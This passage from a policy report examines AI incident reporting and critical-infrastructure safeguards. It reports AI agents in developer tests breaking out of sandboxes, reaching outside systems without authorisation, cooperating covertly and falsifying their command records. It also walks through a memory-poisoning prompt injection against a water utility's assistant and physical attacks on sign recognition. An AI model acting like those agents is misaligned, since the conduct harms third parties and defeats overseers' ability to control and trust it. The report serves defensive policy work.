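A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching the records of its earlier tests. A developer that had to report every suspicious event might keep fewer records or search them less carefully. Companies can also disagree about whether an event "could have" caused harm. Actual harm, such as an injury or a stopped water supply, is usually easier to establish.

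These objections are convincing against a duty to report every near miss, but much less so against a duty to report when a developer's agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. Investigators can establish that such access occurred without predicting what might have happened. It also seems rare enough for regulators to handle, since Anthropic's search found only six such runs. This narrow rule would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not anybody was hurt, and it would exclude an injection that a filter blocked. It would not cover the visa applications, because the model used a public form. Nor would it cover OpenAI's internal warning on 5 July, unless lawmakers extended it to agents that take over their own developer's systems.

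## What should an incident report contain, and who should see it?

If a water utility reports that an AI agent ignored a pump alarm but doesn't explain why, other utilities can do little with the report. That explanation may reveal private emails, passwords and the vendor's trade secrets, so the utility can't share all of it with everyone.

### Describing an incident as a path

Pustozerova and colleagues drew up their list of what to report with 23 experts from universities and industry. These experts appear to be co-authors, since the paper has 25 authors, two of whom were editors. They contributed on their own specialties and didn't necessarily endorse the rest. The paper describes no survey or vote and calls its list preliminary, so the list is informed opinion rather than a measured consensus.

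Its central point is that an agent's incident is a sequence of steps. An agent can go wrong through a series of actions that each look harmless, whereas an image classifier may fail on a single input. Suppose a stranger emails the utility on 4 March.

1. The assistant retrieves the email that day while answering an employee's question.
2. It saves a note in its memory that vibration alarms from pump 7 are false.
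3. On 20 October, the alarm goes off. The assistant reads the note and tells the scheduling agent that the pump needs no visit.
4. The scheduling agent trusts this message and sends the only available crew elsewhere.

A report that covered only 20 October would describe an assistant ignoring an alarm, and investigators would probably blame the model. They would need the original message, the memory write, the memory read and the handover between the agents to find the attack.

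| Part of the path | What the report should record |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The conversation with the user and the text the model produced while working out what to do |
| Data and memory | The source and version of outside data, and everything the agent read or wrote |
| Autonomy | How freely the agent could act by design, and how freely it acted during the incident |
| Tools | The tools available, the calls the agent made, their inputs and results, and any effects on the operating system |
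| Identity and delegation | Whose permissions the agent used, who started the task, each handover, and which components trusted each other |
| Other agents | The planned arrangement of agents, the agents that took part, and the messages between them |

Several fields in the report cover both what the design allowed and what happened, because the difference can be important. For example, the design may require an employee to approve every work order, but in practice they may click "approve" without reading it.

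The list also includes the authentication tokens the agent used. A report should identify each token without including the secret itself, or anyone who steals the report could use any token that is still valid.

### Starting from the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, begin with possible causes and ask what evidence would confirm each one. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and they distinguish three kinds of cause:

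- System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data, its system prompt or the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, an overly powerful tool or a hostile web page.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

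Public information about EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw, doesn't show whether the model mistook the hostile email's instructions for a legitimate request or recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need Copilot's logs, its reasoning text and documents about its defences. Even the reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

This earlier framework has a lot to do with prompt injection, so Pustozerova and colleagues understate its relevance to security when they describe it as focused on non-security incidents. Their own list does add memory reads and writes, the chain of delegation, trust boundaries and communication between agents, all of which matter in the pump 7 example.

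The earlier framework, by Ezell and colleagues, gives more practical guidance on what to send. The report would include the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs and records of recent changes, and give them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators might also get secure access to the model.

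Official forms ask for less about the path. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares templates from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the full explanation for the final report. It also asks for an end date without defining it, so one company might give the day the harm stopped and another the day it repaired the system. The OECD form asks about autonomy and interacting systems and has a category for intentional misuse, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that none of its 29 fields focuses on the attacker or the weakness exploited.

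### Why six months of logs may not be enough

If the utility kept its logs for only the six months the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, it could delete the 4 March log on 4 September. The alarm would go off more than six weeks later. Investigators would find the false note in memory, but no record of the email that produced it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't require specific log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An operator could keep its logs for years and still lack the evidence it needs.

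Some AI companies keep much less. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage, which could make a thorough investigation impossible.

Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would give an intruder a large collection of private conversations to steal. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention periods for agents with riskier tasks or tools. The utility could also keep a short record of each memory entry's source for as long as the entry exists. One line pointing to the email of 4 March would take almost no space and would let investigators trace the note to a stranger.

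The utility should store these records where the assistant can't change them, because a hijacked agent may alter its own logs. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their command records even though no attacker had told them to.

### Aviation's confidential reports

AI laws don't require most incidents to be reported, so much of what others could learn from them depends on voluntary disclosure. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals often require opposite designs. The threat of a fine, for example, gives a company good reason to disclose as little as possible.

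The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has been called the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and other hazards to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, chose NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't regulate them. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter before it shares the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

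Wei and Heim attribute people's trust in the system to NASA's role. That is evidence about people's willingness to report, but it doesn't establish how many accidents the reports prevented. Many overlapping programmes have made flying safer, so the effect of this one would be hard to isolate.

There is some evidence that reporting helps in other fields. Wei and Heim cite research showing that public reports to regulators improved product safety, especially where the regulator could take action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions evidence that reporting systems can prevent costly incidents or recalls. These findings support reporting in general but not the aviation model in particular, since regulators with the power to punish may also get results.

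AI meets only some of the conditions that help the aviation system:

- **A trusted recipient.** AI has no counterpart to NASA's role, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses. Of nine existing collections compared by Bieringer and colleagues, three took direct submissions and only one used anonymous reports.
- **Protection that matters to the reporter.** A pilot may fear losing a licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose but may fear an employer or a lawsuit. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*, which proposes a similar system for cybersecurity, considers both civil and regulatory liability. A promise from a regulator doesn't stop a customer from suing.
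- **A crowd to hide in.** Thousands of flights resemble one another, but only a few companies develop the most capable models. Removing OpenAI's name from an account of the Hugging Face attack would fool nobody. Anonymity is more realistic for the many ordinary businesses that use the same few agents.
- **Awareness of the near miss.** A pilot who almost hits another aircraft usually knows it. The utility may never learn that its assistant obeyed a stranger.

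Reports from people are still valuable. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Wei and Heim deliberately exclude attacks on AI systems from their recommendations, which limits how directly the aviation model applies. A pilot's report about a confusing runway sign helps hardly anyone except other pilots, but a detailed report about a successful injection may help the next attacker, so the recipient has to be more careful about what it publishes.

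### ISACs in finance and energy

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) spreads warnings among companies in the same sector. A bank that discovers a phishing campaign might send the financial sector's ISAC the sender's address and a description of the malware. Analysts check the information, remove the bank's name if necessary and warn other members, who can block the same sender. The organisation that runs the electricity sector's ISAC in North America also enforces reliability standards, so it keeps the ISAC separate from its enforcement staff.

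Banks and power companies have reasons to take part. They use similar systems and face the same attackers, so a warning from one is often useful to another within hours. They also need to trust that other members will follow the rules on passing information along.

It is difficult to measure how many attacks this prevents, because a blocked attack may leave little trace and companies that join an ISAC may already have had better security. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. These rankings show that experts want more sharing, but they aren't evidence of its effects. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, though the conflicts of interest they disclose mostly concern recommendations about testing, auditing and monitoring.

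Sharing incident reports between AI companies would be useful because many attacks work on more than one model. An attacker can reword a prompt injection more easily than a criminal group can replace all its servers, so a warning should describe the trick, such as presenting a harmful action as a simulation, as well as the exact text.

If Anthropic had immediately noticed and shared Claude's first break-in during Irregular's tests, Irregular might have fixed its test environments before Gemini's breaches a month later. But an ISAC can only distribute warnings about incidents that someone has noticed.

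It is unclear whether any ISAC dedicated to AI is operating yet. The US government's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, and a year later Gekker and colleagues still listed dedicated sharing systems as something to be built. The Linux Foundation's draft guidelines for exchanging incident data could give such a centre a common format, but an organisation would still have to run the centre. For now, the utility could send its warning to the existing ISAC for water companies, which could reach other utilities with similar equipment but not necessarily the developers of the AI models they use.

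### Independent investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't issue regulations. The companies involved contribute expertise during an investigation and in return get early access to information that could help them prevent another accident. Wei and Heim argue that this, together with the board's insulation from politics, makes companies more willing to participate.

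Cybersecurity has struggled to copy aviation's methods of learning from incidents. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a Belfer Center report on a workshop about those methods, says the first problem for a cyber investigation board is finding out about incidents. Companies often keep break-ins secret because they fear liability, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. The report also found that cybersecurity had no authoritative, independent investigations devoted to learning lessons. The US government later set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, but dismissed its members in January 2025.

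CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends considering a safety board for significant AI incidents. The board would look for root causes and use its findings to advise developers and lawmakers.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI is the closest recent example, but it lacked much of the NTSB's independence because its scope was limited and OpenAI had the right to remove information from the report. A permanent board could have set its own scope and asked why OpenAI resumed testing after the warning of 5 July.

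An independent board could also compare incidents across companies. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty testing environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, rather than on models outsmarting their developers. Anthropic explains its own breaches similarly. The board could test this explanation at several companies, including by checking whether models behaved differently once they recognised that a target was real.

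Lawmakers would have to give an AI board a right to the logs, and companies would have to preserve them. The NTSB has a comparable power to subpoena records from a company that refuses to cooperate. The board would also need people who understand AI models, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate.

### Who gets which version?

One report can't serve both an investigator, who needs every detail, and the public, which needs to know whether a problem is widespread, so the utility could prepare several versions of its report on pump 7.

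| Reader | What the utility shares | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The email, the model version and logs of the affected sessions | Unrelated correspondence |
| An investigator | The full path and, on request, complete logs | Working passwords and tokens |
| Other utilities | How the attack worked and how to check an agent's memory for false notes | Names and, at first, the exact text of the email |
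| The public | The cause, the harm and the repairs, once publishing is safe | Personal information and instructions that would help an attacker |

**Protection from punishment.** Protecting people who report could let careless companies escape responsibility. To avoid this, lawmakers can bar regulators from using the report itself to punish anyone, but let them act on evidence from elsewhere. They could also require companies to report serious breaches to a regulator, while staff report near misses voluntarily to a body that can't fine anyone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects people who report, and has their names removed.

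**Secrecy and public knowledge.** If every report stays confidential, customers can't tell whether a failure is isolated or the tenth in the same product. The Belfer Center wants an investigation board to publish as much as practicable. Publishing only totals protects companies better, but a total can still reveal one company's figure. Suppose three companies report 12 incidents in total. Someone who controls two of them and knows that those two reported seven can work out that the third reported five. The body receiving the reports could combine more companies in each total or delay publication, but either would make the information less useful.

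If the first report is due within two or three days, the company may still know very little. That report should therefore be short and cover which system was involved, what it accessed, whether the problem is continuing and whether the company has saved the logs. The company can explain the causes later, and an incomplete first report is harmful mainly if nobody asks for the missing information.

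**Broad definitions.** Sidhu and colleagues report that Dixon and Frase of CSET favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. Supporters of broad reporting argue that small harms can add up to a serious problem that nobody would see in a single report. But the recipient has to find the few reports that matter among many failed attacks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore lists filtering as an essential part of a reporting system. An agency would probably learn nearly as much from a monthly count of blocked prompt injections as from hundreds of separate forms, and full reports could be limited to cases where the agent acted on the injection. The amount of paperwork could also depend on severity, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests.

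A central store of incident reports would be a target for attackers, because it would show which companies have weaknesses and how to exploit them. It is safest for operators to keep the complete logs, under a duty to preserve them, and for the central store to hold only what other people need. However, an operator might lose or alter the logs, so a regulator may want copies for the most serious cases.

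Pustozerova and colleagues also describe more unusual attacks that exploit the reporting process. An attacker could provoke an incident to force a company to disclose secrets in its report, or hide stolen data in a long report. A report about a prompt injection may also contain the injection, which could compromise any AI agent that an agency uses to sort incoming reports.

### How many incidents go unreported?

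Companies often fail to report incidents even when they have a duty to, though it is hard to say how often. *Learning from safety science* (2025) finds that cybersecurity incidents are under-reported, that reporting channels are missing, and that people are unsure what they should report. The Belfer Center adds that existing rules leave companies to judge whether many incidents qualify, which hides a share of incidents that is hard to measure. The SEC's materiality test is one such rule.

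Other sectors have similar problems. In healthcare, CSET attributes fragmented and inconsistent reporting to the lack of a common framework for AI incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues say that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei and Heim warn that regulators can add to the problem if they avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad.

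The Commission said that OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the EU AI Act about its models' interaction with RubyGems. One case doesn't establish how often companies fail to report, but it shows that a well-staffed company may not file every report its regulator expects.

A regulator can't tell how many incidents went unreported by counting the reports it receives. It needs a separate count, which it could get by examining a random sample of a company's logs. If the sample contained 20 reportable incidents and the company had reported five of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 25%. Anthropic's review of its old test runs shows that such a search can uncover incidents that neither the developer nor the victims had noticed. The regulator could do this only if the company had kept its logs.

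## Which safeguards from other critical infrastructure carry over to AI?

Power grids, cars and medical devices had safety and security rules before companies added AI to them. Most of these rules are still useful, but several depend on conditions that a language model doesn't meet.

An AI system connected to equipment can cause physical harm in three ways. It can misread a camera or sensor, make a wrong recommendation that a person accepts, or send a wrong command. The hypothetical water utility's assistant can cause harm only in the first two ways because it has no connection to the pumps. A model that adjusts a plant's chlorine dose can also send wrong commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian agencies that led the joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice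 them.

### How easily can an attacker fool a camera?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers often test this on road signs. A sticker may keep a car's software from detecting a stop sign, or a printed pattern may make the software detect a sign that isn't there.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to use stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four commercial car models. They couldn't see the cars' software, so they developed the stickers on public models. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public model and car, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But an attack worked every time against certain functions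 of certain cars.

Poor copies of the attacks don't explain the low rate, since the copies did about as well as the originals or better on the public models. Wang and colleagues think a major reason is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the software every time it could detect the sign, while an attacker who wants to create a fake one has to succeed only once. If the software has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, the chances of success are

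hiding a sign: p^n

creating a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign every time on only about 12% of approaches. A fake sign that works just 10% of the time is detected at least once on about 88% of them. These figures assume the chances are independent, which real camera images aren't, but they show why an attack with a high success rate against a model may have little effect on a car.

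Fake signs have worked much better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that look like advertisements or graffiti to people and like traffic signs to software. The patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time across the physical tests and 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two car brands. The two studies share some researchers, and their results are compatible because one hid signs and the other created them.

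An attack that fools a self-driving car's camera may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks fooled one component more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made cars leave their lane before a driver could react. A utility that uses a camera to read gauges would likewise need to test the whole process, including how staff and equipment respond to a false reading.

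These were all researchers' tests. Outside the laboratory, spammers have long altered messages to get past filters, but there is much less public evidence of physical attacks. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that the chief technology officer of US Central Command later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets by matching images. His confirmation does not establish whether the tyres worked, and a missile can match images without a trained model.

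### What the safeguards rely on

| Safeguard | Condition it relies on | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones (IEC 62443) | Engineers know what crosses each boundary and what it can do on the other side | With changes, because ordinary text can carry instructions |
| Hard-wired limits | A simple device can measure the unsafe condition | Yes, for physical equipment |
| Manual fallback | Staff have the skill and time to take over | With changes: staff need regular practice |
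| Mandatory standards with audits and fines (NERC CIP) | Auditors can check whether the operator did a defined task | With changes: model behaviour needs new tests |
| Security review before sale (FDA) | The product has a defined use and stays close to the reviewed version | With changes for a single-purpose product, but not for a general-purpose model |
| Security management as a condition of approval (UN Regulation 155) | An authority can keep the product off the market | With changes: somebody needs that power over AI |
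| Redundant systems | The systems fail independently | Not if they run the same model |

### Separate network zones

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers following it divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs, identify the channels, called conduits, through which the zones communicate, and block all other traffic. Each zone gets a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against experts with extensive resources).

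The water utility's pumps and offices are in separate zones, and the only conduit between them is the one-way copy of the sensor logs. Zone separation is valuable for AI because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

The joint guidance warns that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A new pump controller that connects to its maker's cloud service would add a conduit that might not appear on the utility's network diagram. The agencies therefore advise asking suppliers whether their AI can run on site, and insisting on being able to turn off its features.

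Separation is weaker where the permitted traffic contains text for a language model to read. A firewall can verify that a message came from an approved mail server, but not whether the model will treat a sentence in the message as an instruction. The assistant can also affect the control network without connecting to it, for example when an operator reads its advice to "close valve 12" on an office screen and closes the valve.

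The utility should therefore treat outside text and operational advice as conduits, and decide what checks each needs. For example, before closing the valve, the operator could confirm the reason on a control-room display that the assistant can't change.

### Hard-wired limits and manual control

A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command a computer sends. This kind of protection suits AI very well because nobody has to predict or explain the model's behaviour. For example, an attacker who hijacks a model can't use it to release a dangerous dose of chlorine if the pump is physically unable to deliver one.

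An AI model should not be able to change the safety limits placed on it. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A mechanical limit protects better than one that software can change over a network, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

Engineers must also be able to express the danger as something a device can measure. Pressure, temperature and dose are easy to measure, but no valve can detect that a crew is repairing the wrong pump or that an assistant has emailed private correspondence to a stranger. An attacker could also do damage without exceeding the limits, for instance by switching a pump on and off until it wears out.

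Manual control helps when the computers are unavailable or nobody trusts them. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Staff restored power within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand.

The joint guidance calls for a way to return AI-enabled processes to conventional automation or manual operation. It recommends setting thresholds for the switch in advance, such as a minimum accuracy. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. Training can include checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or the sound of a machine.

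Whether people can take over also depends on how quickly they have to act. The water utility's staff usually have hours to plan a repair, but equipment that protects a power line has to respond in a fraction of a second, so its fallback has to be conventional automation. Each month, the utility's staff could plan some repairs without the assistant. This would be somewhat less efficient, but it would show whether they still know how.

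### Mandatory standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for organisations that run the high-voltage grid. These organisations must restrict electronic access, assess new security patches at least every 35 days and track configuration changes, among other duties. Auditors check the evidence of compliance, and US law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. A 2019 settlement included a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

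Most of these safeguards can apply to the computers and accounts around an AI system. An auditor can check whether an agent has its own credentials, whether the operator keeps the agent's logs, and who approved a new tool.

But the standards might not cover the agent. NERC defines the relevant computer systems as those whose failure or misuse could harm grid equipment within 15 minutes. A maintenance assistant whose bad advice leaves a transformer unrepaired for a week would probably fall outside that definition. The 15-minute test makes sense for a control system but misses harm that develops slowly through human decisions.

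Auditing the model is harder. A vendor can replace a hosted model without the operator changing anything, and no agreed test establishes whether a model resists prompt injection well enough. The joint guidance notes that international AI standards mostly fit office IT, and that AI decisions can be difficult to trace for an audit. A standard could require operators to record model versions and repeat their tests after every change. It would also have to specify who attacks the system and how many attempts they get. Otherwise, a company could pass by replaying old attacks that its model already resists.

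A mandatory standard also needs a regulator with authority to enforce it. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water industry groups sued.

### Security review before sale

In 2019, Medtronic recalled some of its insulin pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change the dose, and the company couldn't adequately update them. To help prevent such situations, US law has since 2023 required companies that want to sell a connected medical device to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, show that they can supply updates, and provide a software bill of materials.

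The FDA can review a device because it knows what the device is for. For software that detects irregular heartbeats, the reviewer knows what a correct result looks like and which errors could hurt a patient. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices seek advance approval for certain updates. The manufacturer describes what it plans to change and how it will test the result, and doesn't need a new approval if it follows the plan.

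Advance approval would suit the water utility's assistant. Its supplier could agree that a new model must pass specified tests on maintenance tasks and emails containing injected instructions before it replaces the old one. A review of the underlying general-purpose model couldn't replace these tests, because the model's developer doesn't know which tools and documents each customer will connect. The utility would also need to repeat some tests whenever it added a tool, even if the model stayed the same.

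A bill of materials carries over easily, but it only helps trace components and can't show that a model is safe. The joint guidance calls for OT suppliers to list their software and disclose where they host their AI models. It also proposes that AI vendors tell customers about any sign that the system can give improper advice or act inappropriately. These disclosures would cover problems that might never receive a CVE number, so they may be more useful to the utility than a longer list of components.

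### Security management for vehicles

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, makes a vehicle's approval depend partly on how its manufacturer manages security. The manufacturer must show that it can identify risks, including those from suppliers, and detect and respond to attacks on vehicles already on the road. A certificate for this management system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for each vehicle type, and must report to the authority on its security monitoring at least once a year.

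The European Union applied the regulation to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its older design didn't comply. The United States doesn't use this approval system; manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

This seems to be the regulatory approach best suited to AI, because it assumes that new attacks will appear after approval and requires the manufacturer to keep responding to them. A similar certificate could cover how an AI developer isolates its tests, handles alerts and warns customers. Before renewing it, an inspector could examine events such as OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the warning of 5 July.

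A general-purpose model can go on sale in the EU without prior approval, though the AI Office can restrict it afterwards. An approval system would also have to cover companies' internal testing, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't part of a product. A good management process doesn't guarantee a secure model, so the approving authority would still need to test individual systems.

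### Why two copies of a model aren't a backup

Engineers often install a second system in case the first one fails. If two systems each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time. The formula for failures that may be related is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails when A fails).

If A and B are copies of one model reading the same input, B can be almost certain to fail whenever A does. The pair then fails nearly 1% of the time, almost 100 times as often as the independent pair. Random variation in the models' output can make their failures overlap slightly less. If B fails on half of the inputs on which A fails, both fail on 0.5% of inputs.

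These figures describe ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail. Using a different model as the backup helps, but perhaps not much, because many prompt injections work on several models. Image models can also share weaknesses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a single camouflage pattern that succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests against each of three families of image model. The target was a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle, and the rates don't show how often all three families failed on the same image.

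Ordinary programs have a milder version of this problem. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The best backup for a model is something that works differently and gets its information from a different source. A float switch that stops a pump when a tank is full takes no text input, so a prompt injection has no effect on it. By contrast, two unrelated AI models that both read a falsified sensor log will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

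Failures could also spread from one operator to others, and not only through a shared model. Thapa and colleagues describe how AI systems that protect neighbouring equipment might react to each other and make a disturbance worse. But only 23 of the 226 sources in their review covered failures spreading between systems, and they call the empirical evidence sparse. Operators have good reason to plan for such a failure, but nobody knows how likely it is.

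### Guidance for operators

The joint guidance sets out four principles: understand AI, decide whether it suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary, and companies that sell security products, including Cisco, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it.

Under the second principle, operators should consider whether established technology would meet the need before they choose AI. The agencies' example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. It must also raise few false alarms, because these distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

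The agencies advise comparing false alarms with the number of real faults, since a seemingly accurate system can still give mostly false warnings. Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 pumps are about to fail. A model that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps will raise about nine real alarms and 50 false ones. Only 15% of its warnings will be correct, and staff may start to ignore them. An attacker could cause the same loss of trust by triggering false alarms for a few weeks before doing any damage.

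In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues argue that AI security research often assumes resources that operators don't have, such as full access to the model and plenty of time for testing. They propose five criteria for judging whether a security measure would work in critical infrastructure. The table shows how they apply to the water utility.

| Criterion | What the utility would need to show |
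|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | Staff can stop a false work order before a crew acts on it |
| Explainability | A dispatcher can see which email or reading led to a recommendation, how uncertain it is and what to do instead |
| Robustness against attacks | The assistant stays acceptably safe when an attacker combines methods, such as an injected email and a falsified sensor reading |
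| Supply-chain protection | Staff know which model and components they use and can quickly return to earlier versions |
| Incident response | Staff can isolate the model, its documents and its permissions while the water supply continues |

The first criterion is especially useful because it includes human delays as well as the speed of the software. Suppose a monitor flags a false work order within two seconds, a dispatcher reads the alert after 15 minutes, a supervisor takes another 30 to approve a cancellation, and phoning the crew takes ten. The utility then needs about 55 minutes to contain the error, and it fails the test if the crew reaches the pump in 40. Letting the dispatcher cancel the order without approval would reduce the time to about 25 minutes.

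Thapa and colleagues don't present the criteria as a complete compliance framework. An auditor would still need a time limit, and one suitable for a pump repair would be far too long for a power line.

### Would older standards have prevented the 2026 breaches?

Thallam argues that long-established security standards could have prevented the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not the models are as powerful as their developers claim. He also suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

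Anthropic's breaches fit his argument. A "misunderstanding" with the outside testing company left the models with internet access, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). A network that blocked outgoing connections by default would have kept the models from reaching real companies. People can still misapply a standard, but a connection test before each run could have revealed this mistake.

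The OpenAI case is harder because the company's agent, Axios reports, escaped by finding a zero-day, a flaw that defenders didn't know about and so hadn't patched. But established standards call for further layers of protection in case one barrier fails, and for staff to investigate alerts, which OpenAI had received on 27 June and 5 July. Following those standards might have stopped the attack in July, even if it couldn't have prevented the first escape.

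Other parts of the case support the argument for new controls. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Hugging Face said an autonomous agent carried out the attack from start to finish. The agents also cooperated when they were supposed to work separately, and some falsified their command records. Logging that meets ordinary rules might not reveal either problem, so test environments for agents need tamper-proof logs and monitoring for cooperation between agents.

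Thallam's argument is stronger for tests, which a developer can usually disconnect from the outside world, than for agents in everyday use. The water utility's assistant has to read strangers' emails to do its job, and even a perfectly configured firewall will let a hostile one through. Separate credentials and least privilege reduce the damage such an email can do, but the utility also needs newer controls, such as tracking which outside text influenced a tool call and checking what the assistant has stored in its memory. Thapa and colleagues likewise find that existing frameworks offer useful principles but too little practical help with models that a vendor controls.

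Newer controls, such as prompt-injection filters, would be a poor substitute for older ones. An operator who buys a filter but lets the AI assistant use a shared administrator password has spent money on the less reliable protection. A utility should first separate its networks, limit the assistant's permissions and make sure its pumps can run safely without AI.
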